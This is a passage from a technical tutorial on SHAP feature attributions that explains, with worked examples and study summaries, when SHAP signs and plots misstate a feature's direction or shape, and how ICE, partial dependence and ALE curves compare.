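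In a monotone increasing model, the SHAP value can change sign only once as the feature rises, from negative to positive. But the change need not happen at the feature's mean. For $f(x)=x^2$ with $x$ uniform between 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5, but the SHAP value stays negative until $x$ reaches 0.577. At 0.55, $x$ is above its mean and its SHAP value is negative, so someone who applied the linear rule would wrongly conclude that the prediction falls with $x$. The rule is safe at the extremes, because a row with the highest value in the background data can't have a negative SHAP value for that feature. If an analyst knows that a model is monotone but not in which direction, the sign of a nonzero interventional SHAP value in such a row shows the direction.

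The converse of demand monotonicity is false, because SHAP values can rise with a feature in every row even though the prediction falls in some. Suppose half of all patients take a drug, and 10% are allergic to it, independently of who takes it. In the model, the drug adds 4 points to the predicted chance of recovery for most patients and subtracts 2 points for allergic ones, so its average effect is +3.4 points. For an allergic patient, switching from no drug to the drug raises the drug's SHAP value by the average of +3.4 and −2, which is 0.7 points. An allergic patient who takes the drug has a SHAP value of +0.35 for it, although stopping would raise their predicted chance of recovery by 2 points.

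This happens because only the coalition with all the other features describes the patient's actual situation. Its weight is $1/d$, which is one half here but one twentieth in a model with 20 features. The other coalitions measure the drug's effect in rows where at least one value comes from another patient.

### Conditional SHAP can reverse a direction

Demand monotonicity can fail for conditional SHAP even in a linear model. Let

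$$f(x_1,x_2)=x_1+3x_2,$$

where both features are standard normal with a correlation of −0.8. Raising $x_1$ by 1 always raises the prediction by 1. However, somebody who learns only that $x_1$ is high will expect $x_2$ to be low, and $x_2$ matters three times as much. The expected prediction given $x_1$ alone is $x_1-2.4x_1=-1.4x_1$. Given $x_2$ alone, it is $3x_2-0.8x_2=2.2x_2$. Feature 1 therefore adds $-1.4x_1$ when it comes first and $x_1+0.8x_2$ when it comes second, and the average is

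$$\phi_1=-0.2x_1+0.4x_2.$$

With $x_2$ fixed, the SHAP value of feature 1 falls as $x_1$ rises. In the row (1, 0), it is −0.2, compared with +1 for interventional SHAP. The pattern across the dataset is even more misleading because rows with a high $x_1$ tend to have a low $x_2$. On average, the SHAP value of feature 1 falls by 0.52 for each one-unit increase in $x_1$.

For two standardised features with coefficients $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ and correlation $\rho$, the same calculation gives $x_1$ a coefficient of $\beta_1+\rho\beta_2/2$ in its own conditional SHAP value. If $\beta_1=1$ and $\beta_2=3$, the sign of this coefficient reverses when the correlation is below −2/3. A weak feature that is strongly correlated with an influential one is therefore most at risk of this reversal.

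Sundararajan and Najmi give an example with three equally common rows, (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the model $f(x,y)=100x+y$. Feature $y$ has a conditional SHAP value of +16.1 in the row (1, 0) and −7.9 in the row (1, 1), although raising $y$ from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the prediction. They warn that a reader could conclude the model isn't monotone. The value for $y=0$ is positive because $y=0$ occurs only with $x=1$.

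### Log odds and probabilities

A SHAP value can also change sign when the analyst switches a classifier's output from log odds to probabilities. Suppose a model has one feature and three equally common rows, with log odds of 0, 1.8 and 4.

| Feature value | Log odds | SHAP value, log odds | Probability | SHAP value, probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | −1.93 | 0.500 | −0.280 |
| Middle | 1.8 | −0.13 | 0.858 | +0.078 |
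| High | 4 | +2.07 | 0.982 | +0.202 |

The middle row is below the average log odds of 1.93 but above the average probability of 0.780. The probability curve flattens as it approaches 1, so the high row pulls up the average log odds much more than the average probability. The prediction rises with the feature on both scales, so the direction of the effect hasn't changed.

Kumar and Chandran (2021) analyse this in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* for models with two independent, normally distributed features. When a feature is at its mean, its SHAP value in log odds is zero, but knowing the feature's value still removes some uncertainty about the log odds. If the average log odds are positive, most rows are on the flattening part of the curve that converts log odds to probabilities, where less uncertainty means a higher expected probability. The SHAP value in probabilities is therefore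 positive at the mean, and it stays positive slightly below the mean, where the value in log odds is negative.

They simulated a million rows for each of several logistic models to measure how often this happens. When the two features contributed standard deviations of 2 and 1 to the log odds, the signs disagreed in 6.5% of cases if the average log odds were 0, and in 10.7% if they were 1. With standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.01, the signs almost never disagreed, because the probability curve is nearly straight over such a short range. With standard deviations of 200 and 100, the signs disagreed in 21% of cases.

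A bank may care only about whether the model accepts or rejects an applicant, and this yes-or-no output has separate SHAP values. In the model with standard deviations of 2 and 1 and an average of 1, the signs of these values differed from the signs of the log-odds SHAP values in 24% of cases. Kumar and Chandran recommend explaining whichever output the user acts on. This advice is sensible for explaining why a case is above or below average, but it doesn't help with direction, which is the same for log odds and probabilities.

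### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, study what a user can infer about a model's local behaviour from a row and its attributions. The user has to decide between two hypotheses about how the prediction changes as one feature moves within a distance $\delta$ of its current value, such as whether it rises or falls with the feature. In this example, a decision rule's *specificity* is the probability that it answers "rising" when the prediction rises, and its *sensitivity* is the probability that it answers "falling" when the prediction falls. Both are measured on the model for which the rule does worst.

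The main theorem makes four assumptions:

- The attributions are *complete*, which is another name for efficiency: they sum to the prediction minus the average prediction.
- They are *linear*, meaning that in an additive model each feature gets the attribution it would get if its component were the whole model.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine the local behaviour in question with straight lines of any slope elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.
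- Some of the background data lie outside the local interval, at any distance from it.

Interventional SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear. Under these assumptions, specificity and sensitivity add up to at most 1 for every decision rule. Tossing a coin also gives a total of 1, so no rule based on the attributions can guarantee a higher total than random guessing.

The proof works by changing the model far from the row. Let $x$ be uniform between −1 and 1, and let the explained row be at zero. One model predicts $x$ within 0.2 of zero and −1.25 everywhere else. Another predicts $-x$ within 0.2 of zero and −1.25 everywhere else. Both models predict 0 for the row and −1 on average, so both give the row a SHAP value of +1. Yet at zero, the prediction rises with $x$ in the first model and falls in the second. Replacing −1.25 with +1.25 would change both SHAP values to −1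 without changing the local behaviour. Bilodeau and colleagues use sloping lines instead of jumps to prove that any local behaviour can occur with any attribution.

The result applies to two practical tasks. In *recourse*, a person such as a rejected loan applicant wants to know whether to raise or lower a feature to get a better prediction. In *spurious feature* detection, an auditor wants to know whether the prediction responds at all to a feature such as a watermark on an X-ray. Bilodeau and colleagues criticise a study of cancer trials by Ruishan Liu and colleagues for interpreting Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the hazard ratio for survival.

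The theorem limits what a user can infer from an attribution method that is complete and linear. Some later papers have misdescribed it. Sarpong and Commey present it as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, and *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) says it shows that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, although SHAP has both properties.

It is also a worst-case result, so it doesn't show how often the sign is wrong in ordinary models. Bilodeau and colleagues address this with a simple family of models, $f(x)=ax^n-x$, where $a$ is drawn from a standard normal distribution. For a row at $x=1$ and suitable background data with mean zero, the SHAP value and the slope have opposite signs with probability between 25% and 50%. For example, with $n=2$, $a=1$ and a background variance of 0.75, the slope is +1 but the SHAP value is −0.75.

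They then tested neural networks on five tabular datasets (wine, credit approval, chess, proteins and abalone) and three image datasets. For each dataset they trained ten networks and explained 20 test rows. To find the true answer for recourse, they moved one feature up and down by as much as 10% of its range and compared the average predictions on the two sides. Their decision rule was to raise the feature if its attribution exceeded a threshold, and they tried 40 thresholds. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. On tabular data, simpler local methods sometimes did much better, including the gradient (the model's slope at the row) and LIME, which fits a linear model to predictions near the row.

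The recourse experiment is weaker evidence against SHAP than it looks, because its rule leaves out whether the feature is above or below its mean. In a linear model with symmetrically distributed features, positive and negative SHAP values are equally common whether the slope is positive or negative, so the rule would be no better than guessing there too. In that model, an analyst who also looked at the feature's value would get every direction right. The experiment shows that the sign alone is a poor guide to recourse, but it doesn't measure how well an analyst could do with SHAP values and feature values together.

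Bilodeau and colleagues recommend evaluating the model directly on altered copies of the row. Testing a single change, such as raising an applicant's income by €5,000, takes one extra prediction. Checking every possible change takes more predictions. For changes of up to 5% in any of ten features, they estimate that about 20,000 evaluations would detect more than 90% of the cases in which the output changes by over 1%. The estimate assumes a limit on how steeply the output can change.

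The predictions of a tree ensemble change in jumps, so they have no such limit, and their gradient is zero almost everywhere. But the jumps can occur only at the cut-offs in the trees, so one evaluation between each pair of neighbouring cut-offs gives a row's exact response to a feature. An ensemble of 1,000 trees of depth 6 has at most 63,000 splits. If the splits are divided equally among 20 features, about 3,150 predictions cover one feature's whole range for one row.

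### Trees, additive models and monotone models

A tree's predictions are flat between jumps, so trees don't strictly meet the richness assumption of Bilodeau and colleagues. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result that covers them. It calls an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other rows that the explained prediction alone would allow. Interventional SHAP is uninformative in this sense for trees of unlimited depth. A row's SHAP values depend only on the average prediction and on the predictions for points that share at least one exact feature value with the row. A deep enough tree can put each of the other rows in a tiny leaf that contains no such points, so it can give those rows any predictions without changing the SHAP values.

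Limiting a tree's depth makes SHAP informative, because it limits the number of leaves. A boosted ensemble also has a depth limit, but that limit rules out very little, since a sum of 1,000 trees of depth 6 is equivalent to a single tree of depth at most 6,000. Even a low limit doesn't make the sign reliable. For example, a tree with two splits can predict 1 when $x$ is below −0.5 or above 0.5, and 0 in between. If $x$ is uniform between −1 and 1, a row at −0.6 has a SHAP value of +0.5, but raising $x$ to −0.4 lowers the prediction from 1 to 0.

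This problem also affects additive models. The counterexamples of Bilodeau and colleagues are additive, and so are the two models above that share a SHAP value of +1. But a second row is enough to distinguish those two, because their SHAP values at $x=0.1$ are 1.1 and 0.9. In an additive model, the difference between two rows' interventional SHAP values for a feature equals the change in that feature's component.

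In a table that records age in whole years, many rows share each age, so explaining one 45-year-old under an additive model reveals the contribution of age for every other 45-year-old. Günther and colleagues prove that any finite number of SHAP explanations is uninformative for additive models built from trees of unlimited depth, but their theorem assumes continuous features. A new row then never has exactly the same value as an explained one, and the component can take any value in between. For continuous features, the analyst needs some assurance that the curve doesn't change sharply between neighbouring rows.

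A monotonicity constraint avoids the theorem's conclusion about direction, because it excludes every model with the opposite direction. The user then knows the direction without SHAP values, but the size of the local response remains unknown. For example, suppose $x$ is uniform between −1 and 1. One model predicts $x$ everywhere, and another predicts 0 when $x$ is within 0.2 of zero and $x$ elsewhere. Neither model's prediction ever decreases as $x$ increases, and both models give a row at $x=0$ a SHAP value of 0, but a small change to $x$ in that row changes only the first model's prediction.

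Bilodeau and colleagues expect similar results for conditional SHAP but have not proved them, and they say that the proof would need a different technique. Günther and colleagues regard explanations as reasonable heuristics for exploring data or debugging code, where an occasional wrong inference does little harm. For high-stakes decisions, they recommend giving the recipient additional facts about the model, such as a limit on its complexity.

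## What do plots of individual Shapley values show about direction and shape?

An analyst can often see the direction and shape of a feature's effect by plotting many SHAP values together with the feature's own values. The sign of a single SHAP value is a poor guide to direction. The two common plots are the beeswarm plot, which covers all the features at once, and the dependence plot, which covers one feature in more detail.

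### How to read the two plots

A *beeswarm plot* has a horizontal strip for each feature, usually ordered by mean absolute SHAP. Each strip has one dot per row of the dataset. The dot's horizontal position is the feature's SHAP value in that row, and its colour is the feature's value, typically on a scale from blue (low) to red (high). Dots with similar SHAP values pile up, so the strip is thickest where SHAP values are most common.

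A *dependence plot* has the feature's value on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical axis, again with one dot per row. *Using 23 Years of ACS/SBC Data to Understand Backgrounds* (2026), a paper about a Hubble Space Telescope camera, notes that a dot's height is the feature's contribution to the prediction, not the prediction itself. To find the direction of the effect, the reader compares the heights of dots at neighbouring feature values, regardless of whether they lie above or below zero.

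For a feature spread uniformly between −1 and 1 in an additive model, the plots look like this:

| Effect | Beeswarm plot | Dependence plot |
|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily | Blue at the left end, purple in the middle, red at the right end | Dots on a rising line |
| U-shaped, lowest at zero | Purple at the left end, blue and red mixed at the right end | Dots fall, then rise |
| Jumps up at zero | Two piles, blue to purple on the left and purple to red on the right | Two flat levels with a jump between them |

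The point where the dots cross zero in a dependence plot isn't a threshold. In the linear price model of the previous section, the dots form a straight line that crosses zero at 70 square metres only because that is the average area.

### What the colour scale hides

The colours in a beeswarm plot are enough to show a simple trend, but they make a bend hard to see. Suppose floor area is uniformly distributed between 20 and 140 square metres, and the predicted price rises by €3,000 per square metre up to 80 square metres and by €1,000 per square metre after that. The SHAP values run from −€150,000 to +€90,000, with the bend at +€30,000. In the plot, blue changes gradually to red from left to right, and the dots are three times as dense to the right of the bend as to the left.

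A model with no bend can produce dots in the same positions. If the price rises by €2,000 per square metre at every size, and half the apartments are spread evenly between 20 and 110 square metres and the other half between 110 and 140, the SHAP values again run from −€150,000 to +€90,000, with the same change in density at +€30,000. The two beeswarm plots differ only in their colours. At +€30,000, the dots are halfway up the colour scale in the first plot and three quarters of the way up in the second. In a dependence plot, the first model's dots bend visibly and the second's form a straight line.

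A beeswarm plot can show that a threshold exists without showing where it is. In the first section's example, predicted default risk jumps from 5% to 12% when debt reaches 40% of income. If debt is uniform between 0 and 100% of income, the dots form two piles, at −4.2 and +2.8 percentage points. The reader has to locate the threshold by judging which shade of purple separates the piles, and a threshold at 45% would look almost the same. This is harder when the feature is skewed. If a few people owe four times their income and the colour scale extends to their values, debts of 30% and 50% of income both look blue.

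Enouen and Liu describe each strip of a beeswarm plot as a feature's curve, flattened, rotated and stacked with the others. They warn that colour cannot make up for the lost axis, especially when a curve oscillates. They also object to the red-blue scale for feature values, because SHAP plots often use the same two colours for positive and negative contributions. They recommend looking at the curves themselves, or else removing the colour or reporting only the variance of the SHAP values. Removing the colour would prevent misreadings, but it would also remove the plot's only information about direction.

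### The mortality and kidney disease models

Lundberg and colleagues demonstrated both plots in 2019 on medical data. Their mortality data came from NHANES I, a health survey of the US population between 1971 and 1974, with follow-up until 1992. After filtering, the table had 79 features and 14,407 people, of whom 4,785 had died. They trained an XGBoost model of the hazard, the rate of death at a given time, and computed SHAP values for the log of the hazard.

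Age had the highest score, and the beeswarm plot showed that high ages raised the predicted risk. Sex had the second highest score. Being a man instead of a woman added about 0.6 to the log hazard, which multiplies the hazard by 1.8, about the same effect as being seven years older. The dots for both men and women were spread out because the effect of sex depended on other features.

The beeswarm plot also showed rare, large effects that the bar chart of mean absolute SHAP hid. Blood protein had a low score, but a long tail of red dots to the right meant that a high level greatly increased the predicted risk for a few people. Many other medical measurements had similar tails, always to the right. Lundberg and colleagues explain that abnormal measurements can signal an early death in many ways, but few measurements signal an exceptionally long life.

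In the dependence plot for systolic blood pressure, predicted risk started to climb between 120 and 140 mmHg, in line with earlier medical findings. The dots also spread vertically, with SHAP values at 180 mmHg ranging from 0.2 to 0.6. Colouring the dots by age showed that most of this spread was related to age, and that high blood pressure added more to the predicted risk of younger people.

The kidney data had 333 features and covered 10,745 visits by 3,939 patients with chronic kidney disease. The model predicted whether a patient would reach end-stage disease within four years. Its dependence plot for systolic blood pressure turned upward at about 125 mmHg, and blood urea nitrogen, a marker of kidney function, appeared to account for part of the vertical spread in the points.

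This bend describes the model's predictions and doesn't establish a treatment target. Lundberg and colleagues cite the SPRINT trial, in which treating patients to a systolic pressure below 120 instead of 140 lowered cardiovascular risk but didn't affect the progression of kidney disease. The plots may also contain calculation errors. The researchers' software used path-dependent TreeSHAP by default, and Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2025) prove in *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* that its values can differ from interventional SHAP values when features are correlated, even with unlimited data.

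### What the vertical axis contains

The vertical spread in a dependence plot comes from the way Shapley's formula treats interactions. We can split the value function into separate terms, one for each group of features. For two features,

$$m_1=v(1)-v(\varnothing),\qquad m_2=v(2)-v(\varnothing),\qquad m_{12}=v(1,2)-v(1)-v(2)+v(\varnothing).$$

The terms $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the *main effects*, and $m_{12}$ is the interaction. Larger groups have terms of the same kind, defined so that the value of any coalition $S$ is $v(\varnothing)$ plus the terms of all the groups inside $S$.

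Shapley's formula divides each group's term equally among its members, as it did in the two-player game of the first section. The SHAP value of feature $j$ is therefore

$$\phi_j=m_j+\frac12\sum_k m_{jk}+\frac13\sum_{k<l}m_{jkl}+\dots+\frac1d\,m_{1\dots d}.$$

Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2022) prove this for interventional SHAP in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*. In this setting, the main effect $m_j$ depends only on feature $j$ and is that feature's partial dependence curve, shifted by the average prediction.

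The product

$$f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2,$$

with independent features uniform between −1 and 1, has only an interaction. If just one feature is known, the other averages zero, so the expected prediction is zero and there are no main effects. Each SHAP value is half of the interaction, $x_1x_2/2$. Since $|x_1|$ and $|x_2|$ each average ½, mean absolute SHAP is ½ × ½ × ½ = 1/8 for both features.

In the dependence plot for $x_1$, the dots fill two triangles that meet at zero. Their average height is zero at every value of $x_1$, so a curve through the middle of the dots would be flat. Colouring the dots by $x_2$ shows that the SHAP value of $x_1$ rises with $x_1$ when $x_2$ is positive and falls when $x_2$ is negative. Neither feature has a single direction. The beeswarm plot shows blue and red mixed at both ends, so the reader can see that the effect isn't a simple trend but not what it depends on.

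Colouring by $x_2$ gives the correct direction here, but the slopes are only half as steep as they should be. For a fixed $x_2$, the SHAP value changes by $x_2/2$ per unit of $x_1$, while the prediction changes by $x_2$. When a feature has a main effect as well, this halving can reverse the direction. One of Hiabu and colleagues' examples is

$$f(x_1,x_2)=x_1+x_2+2x_1x_2,$$

where both features have mean zero, variance one and a correlation of 0.3. The SHAP value of feature 1 is $x_1+x_1x_2-0.3$. In the row (1, −0.7) it is exactly zero, because the main effect of 0.4 cancels half of the interaction, −0.4. For rows with $x_2=-0.7$, the SHAP values rise with $x_1$ at a slope of 0.3, but the prediction falls at a slope of −0.4. The two slopes have opposite signs whenever $x_2$ is between −1 and −0.5, which covers 15% of rows if the features are normally distributed.

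Thresholds have the same problem. Suppose predicted risk jumps by 6 points at a blood pressure of 140, but only for patients under 50. Those patients make up half the data at every blood pressure, so the jump averages 3 points over all patients. In a model with just these two features, the SHAP values for blood pressure jump by 4.5 points for younger patients, the average of 3 and 6, and by 1.5 points for older patients, the average of 3 and 0. The plot shows a threshold for older patients that doesn't exist in their predictions, and it understates the jump for younger ones.

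Lundberg and colleagues found that people divide credit for an interaction equally. They asked 33 people to explain a "sickness score" that adds 2 points for a fever, 2 for a cough and another 6 if both are present. For a patient with both symptoms and a score of 10, the consensus matched the Shapley values of 5 points for each symptom. But curing the fever would lower the score by 8 points, so an equal division, though it may be fair, doesn't measure the effect of a change.

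### What the scatter means

With exact interventional SHAP values, dots at the same feature value can differ in height only if the feature takes part in an interaction. Vertical scatter is therefore a sign that one curve may not describe every row. With pairwise interactions, the scatter shows only half the difference in the interaction terms. If such interactions cause the whole spread from 0.2 to 0.6 in the mortality plot, for example, the terms differ by up to 0.8.

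Other kinds of SHAP values can scatter for other reasons. Conditional SHAP values of a linear model can depend on correlated features, so the dots can spread out. They can even slope the wrong way, as the previous section showed. Sampling error in KernelSHAP can also scatter the dots.

The Hubble study *Using 23 Years of ACS/SBC Data to Understand Backgrounds* draws a shaded band over each dependence plot, containing the middle 90% of nearby SHAP values. It treats any line that fits inside the band as compatible with the plot, and flags plots with large scatter or sudden spikes as likely to be unreliable. This is a sensible precaution against overinterpreting small fluctuations, but a wide band can also come from a strong interaction that the model has learned accurately. The smoothing window also blurs thresholds. Its standard deviation is 5% of the feature's range, so a sudden jump looks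 like a slope across about a fifth of the range.

### Separating main effects and interactions

To separate the parts of a SHAP value, Lundberg and colleagues introduced *SHAP interaction values*. For features $i$ and $j$, they average the interaction between the two over coalitions $S$ of the other features:

$$\Phi_{ij}=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-2)!}{2\,(d-1)!}\bigl[v(S\cup\{i,j\})-v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\cup\{j\})+v(S)\bigr].$$

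The 2 in the denominator splits the interaction between $\Phi_{ij}$ and $\Phi_{ji}$. Whatever remains of the SHAP value counts as the main effect:

$$\Phi_{ii}=\phi_i-\sum_{j\ne i}\Phi_{ij}.$$

For $x_1x_2$, the interaction value is $x_1x_2/2$ and both main effects are correctly zero. The values for each row of data form a table whose entries sum to the prediction minus the average prediction.

For trees, the algorithm calculates the interaction value between two features by computing the first feature's SHAP values twice, once with the second feature fixed as known and once as unknown, and halving the difference. Repeating this for every other feature multiplies the running time by the number of features, but a method that works for any model would have needed more than three years of processor time on the kidney data.

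In the mortality model, Lundberg and colleagues used these values to remove the interaction with age from the blood-pressure plot, which eliminated most of the vertical spread. Their plot of the interaction between age and sex showed that the difference in predicted risk between men and women was greatest at about age 60. The beeswarm plot didn't show this clearly, because being male raised the predicted risk at every age.

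If three or more features interact, $\Phi_{ii}$ isn't a pure main effect. Take $f=x_1x_2x_3$ with independent features that average zero. The SHAP value of $x_1$ is $f/3$, and its interaction values with $x_2$ and $x_3$ are $f/4$ each. So $\Phi_{11}$ is $f/3-f/2=-f/6$, although $x_1$ has no effect on its own. In a plot, these values would still scatter.

Bordt and von Luxburg generalise the method to interactions of up to $n$ features and call the results $n$-Shapley values. Ordinary SHAP values correspond to $n=1$ and SHAP interaction values to $n=2$. When $n$ equals the number of features, every interaction has its own term and each main effect depends on only one feature. In their example, an income model with ten features, the SHAP values for age formed a scattered cloud that narrowed as $n$ increased and became a single curve at $n=10$.

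High-order interactions are hard to estimate. Bordt and von Luxburg tested this with checkerboard functions, in which several features affect the output only through an interaction among all of them. They could estimate a three-way interaction precisely, but a seven-way one would have needed a prohibitive number of samples. With too few samples, the estimates contained main effects and lower-order interactions that weren't in the function.

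An exact calculation is practical for tree ensembles because a shallow tree uses only a few features. In an example from Hiabu and colleagues, one tree splits on two features and another on three different ones. Treating the trees separately requires 10 averages, compared with 31 for the five features together. Liu and colleagues' faster algorithm, FastPD, processes the background rows once and reuses the results for every explained row. The same calculation produces SHAP values, main effects and interactions.

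Hiabu and colleagues separated main effects from interactions in an XGBoost model of bike rentals. The main effect of the hour peaked at the morning and afternoon commuting times, and predicted rentals rose with temperature. The working-day feature had no main effect, but it interacted strongly with the hour. On working days, the model predicted more rentals in the morning and fewer at night and around noon. An ordinary dependence plot for the working-day feature mixes these positive and negative differences in one cloud of points.

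### Fitting an additive model instead

An analyst can also train a model whose terms are simple enough to plot directly. Enouen and Liu compared a neural network for bike rentals with additive models. The network's squared error was 6.59% of the outcome's variance. An additive model without interactions had an error of 17.4%, but one with a few small interactions had an error of 6.23%. The results were similar for predicting which tree species covers a plot of land. The network was 80.4% accurate, the additive model without interactions 72.4%, and the one with interactions 82.2%.

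In both cases, curves for single features were not enough, but the analyst could plot the missing interactions as heat maps. Enouen and Liu conclude that training an interpretable model is better than explaining a black box when the two are equally accurate. This is good advice for someone who can choose the model. An auditor explaining a model already in use can't substitute another, because two equally accurate models may respond differently to the same feature.

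### How people read the plots

Many published analyses omit the dependence plot, which shows shape best. In a survey of medical papers that used SHAP, *CLE-SH* (2024) found that 81.8% had no dependence plot, and that most of the rest plotted single features without examining interactions. The paper also notes that mixed colours can hide the pattern of even a highly ranked feature from medical experts. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) reports that when a beeswarm plot shows high values of a feature such as "peer influence" with large SHAP values, business researchers conclude that more peer influence raises the predicted probability that a user downloads an app. This inference is correct for an additive model with interventional SHAP, but it can fail when interactions are strong.

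Kaur, Nori and colleagues, in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), tested whether data scientists could use such plots to find faults. They interviewed six data scientists about common problems and then built those problems into census data on income. For example, they replaced the age of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age, which made the predictions spike at 38. Eleven other data scientists, each given a printed tutorial, then explored a model of these data. Five used plots from the `shap` package, including dependence plots, and six used the curves of an additive model.

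Only four of the eleven participants identified the problem with the ages when asked about the relationship between age and income. Three noticed that the researchers had grouped weekly working hours into arbitrary ranges, and one noticed that a job category appeared under several names. These counts combine results from both tools, so they don't measure how well people read SHAP plots alone, but they do show that analysts can miss an error even when it appears as a visible spike in a curve.

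Kaur and colleagues followed this with a survey of 197 data scientists. Few participants could accurately describe what the plots showed, and many trusted them too much. Participants leaned towards deploying the model even when the researchers showed them manipulated explanations that made no sense, although more experienced data scientists did so less often. Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, found a similar difference in interviews and observations of 23 data scientists. Novices used interpretability tools out of curiosity, while experts were more cautious and more concerned with efficiency.

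Interactions may be difficult to understand even for experienced readers. *FINCH* (2025) tested a different kind of plot, which shows how several features jointly affect a prediction. All participants had extensive experience with machine learning and knew SHAP well. They quickly understood the display for one feature, but all struggled with the part that showed interactions, and only three eventually felt they understood it.

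Studies of SHAP plots for single predictions also found problems. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) compared six visualisations, including two from SHAP, and found that higher comprehension went with lower trust. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of experts' views on explanations under European data protection law, some participants found the SHAP plot confusing, and two thought it might mislead people. These plots show how several features contributed to one decision, so the results don't directly measure how well people read a curve or find a threshold.

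Günther and colleagues suggest that whoever provides an explanation should also provide instructions for reading it. Their "explanation card" for SHAP gives several SHAP explanations, reports how stable they are, and adds information about whether they correspond to changes in the prediction. A doctor could then learn whether the SHAP values for blood pressure show how the predicted risk would change with blood pressure. The card cannot confirm this if the model has strong interactions.

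## How can a feature's effect curve be computed directly?

A SHAP dependence plot combines a feature's own effect with shares of its interactions. To see how predictions respond to the feature itself, an analyst can change its value in some rows, run the model on the altered rows and plot the predictions. The three common methods differ in which rows they alter and by how much.

### Individual, averaged and accumulated curves

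An *individual conditional expectation* (ICE) curve shows how the prediction for one row changes with one feature. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) introduced it in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*. For row $i$ and feature $j$, the curve is

$$\text{ICE}_i(x)=f(x,\,x_{i,-j}),$$

where $x_{i,-j}$ holds the row's own values for all the other features. In a price model, the analyst takes one apartment, keeps its location and floor, and computes the predicted price at 20, 30, 40 square metres and so on.

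A *partial dependence* (PD) curve is the average of the ICE curves of all $n$ rows:

$$\text{PD}(x)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}f(x,\,x_{i,-j}).$$

The height of a partial dependence curve for floor area at 100 square metres is the model's average prediction if every apartment had 100 square metres and kept its other features. Jerome Friedman proposed this type of curve in 2001.

Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, introduced *accumulated local effects* (ALE), which alter each row only slightly:

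1. Divide the feature's range into $K$ intervals with endpoints $z_0<z_1<\dots<z_K$, usually so that each contains about the same number of rows.
2. For each row, compute the prediction at the upper and lower ends of its own interval, with the other features unchanged, and subtract.
3. Average these differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from left to right, then shift the curve so that it averages zero over the data.

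As a formula,

$$\text{ALE}(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{k(x)}\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{interval }k}\bigl[f(z_k,x_{i,-j})-f(z_{k-1},x_{i,-j})\bigr]-c,$$

where $k(x)$ is the interval that contains $x$, $n_k$ is the number of rows in interval $k$, and $c$ is the shift.

| Curve | Values tried for the feature | Rows averaged | Predictions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | The whole grid | None | $K$ per row |
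| PD | The whole grid | All | $Kn$ |
| ALE | The two ends of the row's interval | Those in the same interval | $2n$ |

With a grid of 50 values, PD needs 25 times as many predictions as ALE. In an additive model, all three methods recover the feature's component apart from a vertical shift, even if the features are correlated. When features interact, the curves can differ by more than a shift.

### Two features that are always equal

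Let $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$, where $x_2$ always equals $x_1$ and both are uniform between −1 and 1. The prediction for every real row is then $x_1^2$.

The ICE curve for a row with $x_2=a$ is the straight line $ax_1$. For every line that rises, another falls equally steeply, so the PD curve is flat at zero.

To compute ALE by hand, take four intervals and one row in the middle of each:

| Interval for $x_1$ | The row's $x_2$ | Prediction at lower end | Prediction at upper end | Difference | Running total |
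|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to −0.5 | −0.75 | 0.75 | 0.375 | −0.375 | −0.375 |
| −0.5 to 0 | −0.25 | 0.125 | 0 | −0.125 | −0.5 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 | +0.125 | −0.375 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.75 | +0.375 | 0 |

The totals lie on the curve $x^2/2-1/2$. Its average over the feature's range is −1/3, and subtracting this gives $x^2/2-1/6$.

The SHAP value is also $x_1^2/2-1/6$. A row's prediction differs from the average by $x_1^2-1/3$, and both interventional and conditional SHAP split this difference equally between the two features by symmetry. A SHAP dependence plot would therefore show a parabola with no vertical scatter, even though the model is purely an interaction. When features depend on each other, a lack of scatter doesn't rule out interactions.

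PD and ALE disagree because they average over different rows. At $x_1=0.8$, PD combines this value with every $x_2$ from −1 to 1, and the slopes average to zero. ALE uses only rows with $x_1$ near 0.8, where $x_2$ is also near 0.8 and the prediction rises with a slope of 0.8. In this example, the slope of the ALE curve is correct for a small change to $x_1$ in any real row, but the curve doesn't reliably show the effect of a large change. Lowering $x_1$ from 0.8 to −0.8 while $x_2$ stays at 0.8 changes the prediction from 0.64 to −0.64, but the ALE curve has the same height at both values of $x_1$.

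The PD curve also depends on combinations that never occur. The model $g(x_1,x_2)=x_1^2$ gives the same prediction as $f$ for every real row, but its PD curve for $x_1$ is a parabola. No amount of data from this population could show which function predicts better, so the curve's shape depends on how the learning algorithm happened to extrapolate to the empty parts of the square. ALE reduces this problem by staying close to the data, but doesn't remove it, because changing $x_1$ alone always breaks the equality. The ALE curve of $g$ is $x^2-1/3$, which is twice as steep as that of $f$.

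Apley discusses the same product for standard normal features with correlation $\rho$. The PD curve is again flat, and the definition of ALE gives $\rho(x^2-1)/2$ (the paper omits the ½). He thinks the choice between the PD and ALE curves matters little in practice, because nobody should interpret single-feature curves alone when the interaction is this strong. That is good advice here, since a plot of the ICE curves would show the interaction immediately.

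### Recovering known curves

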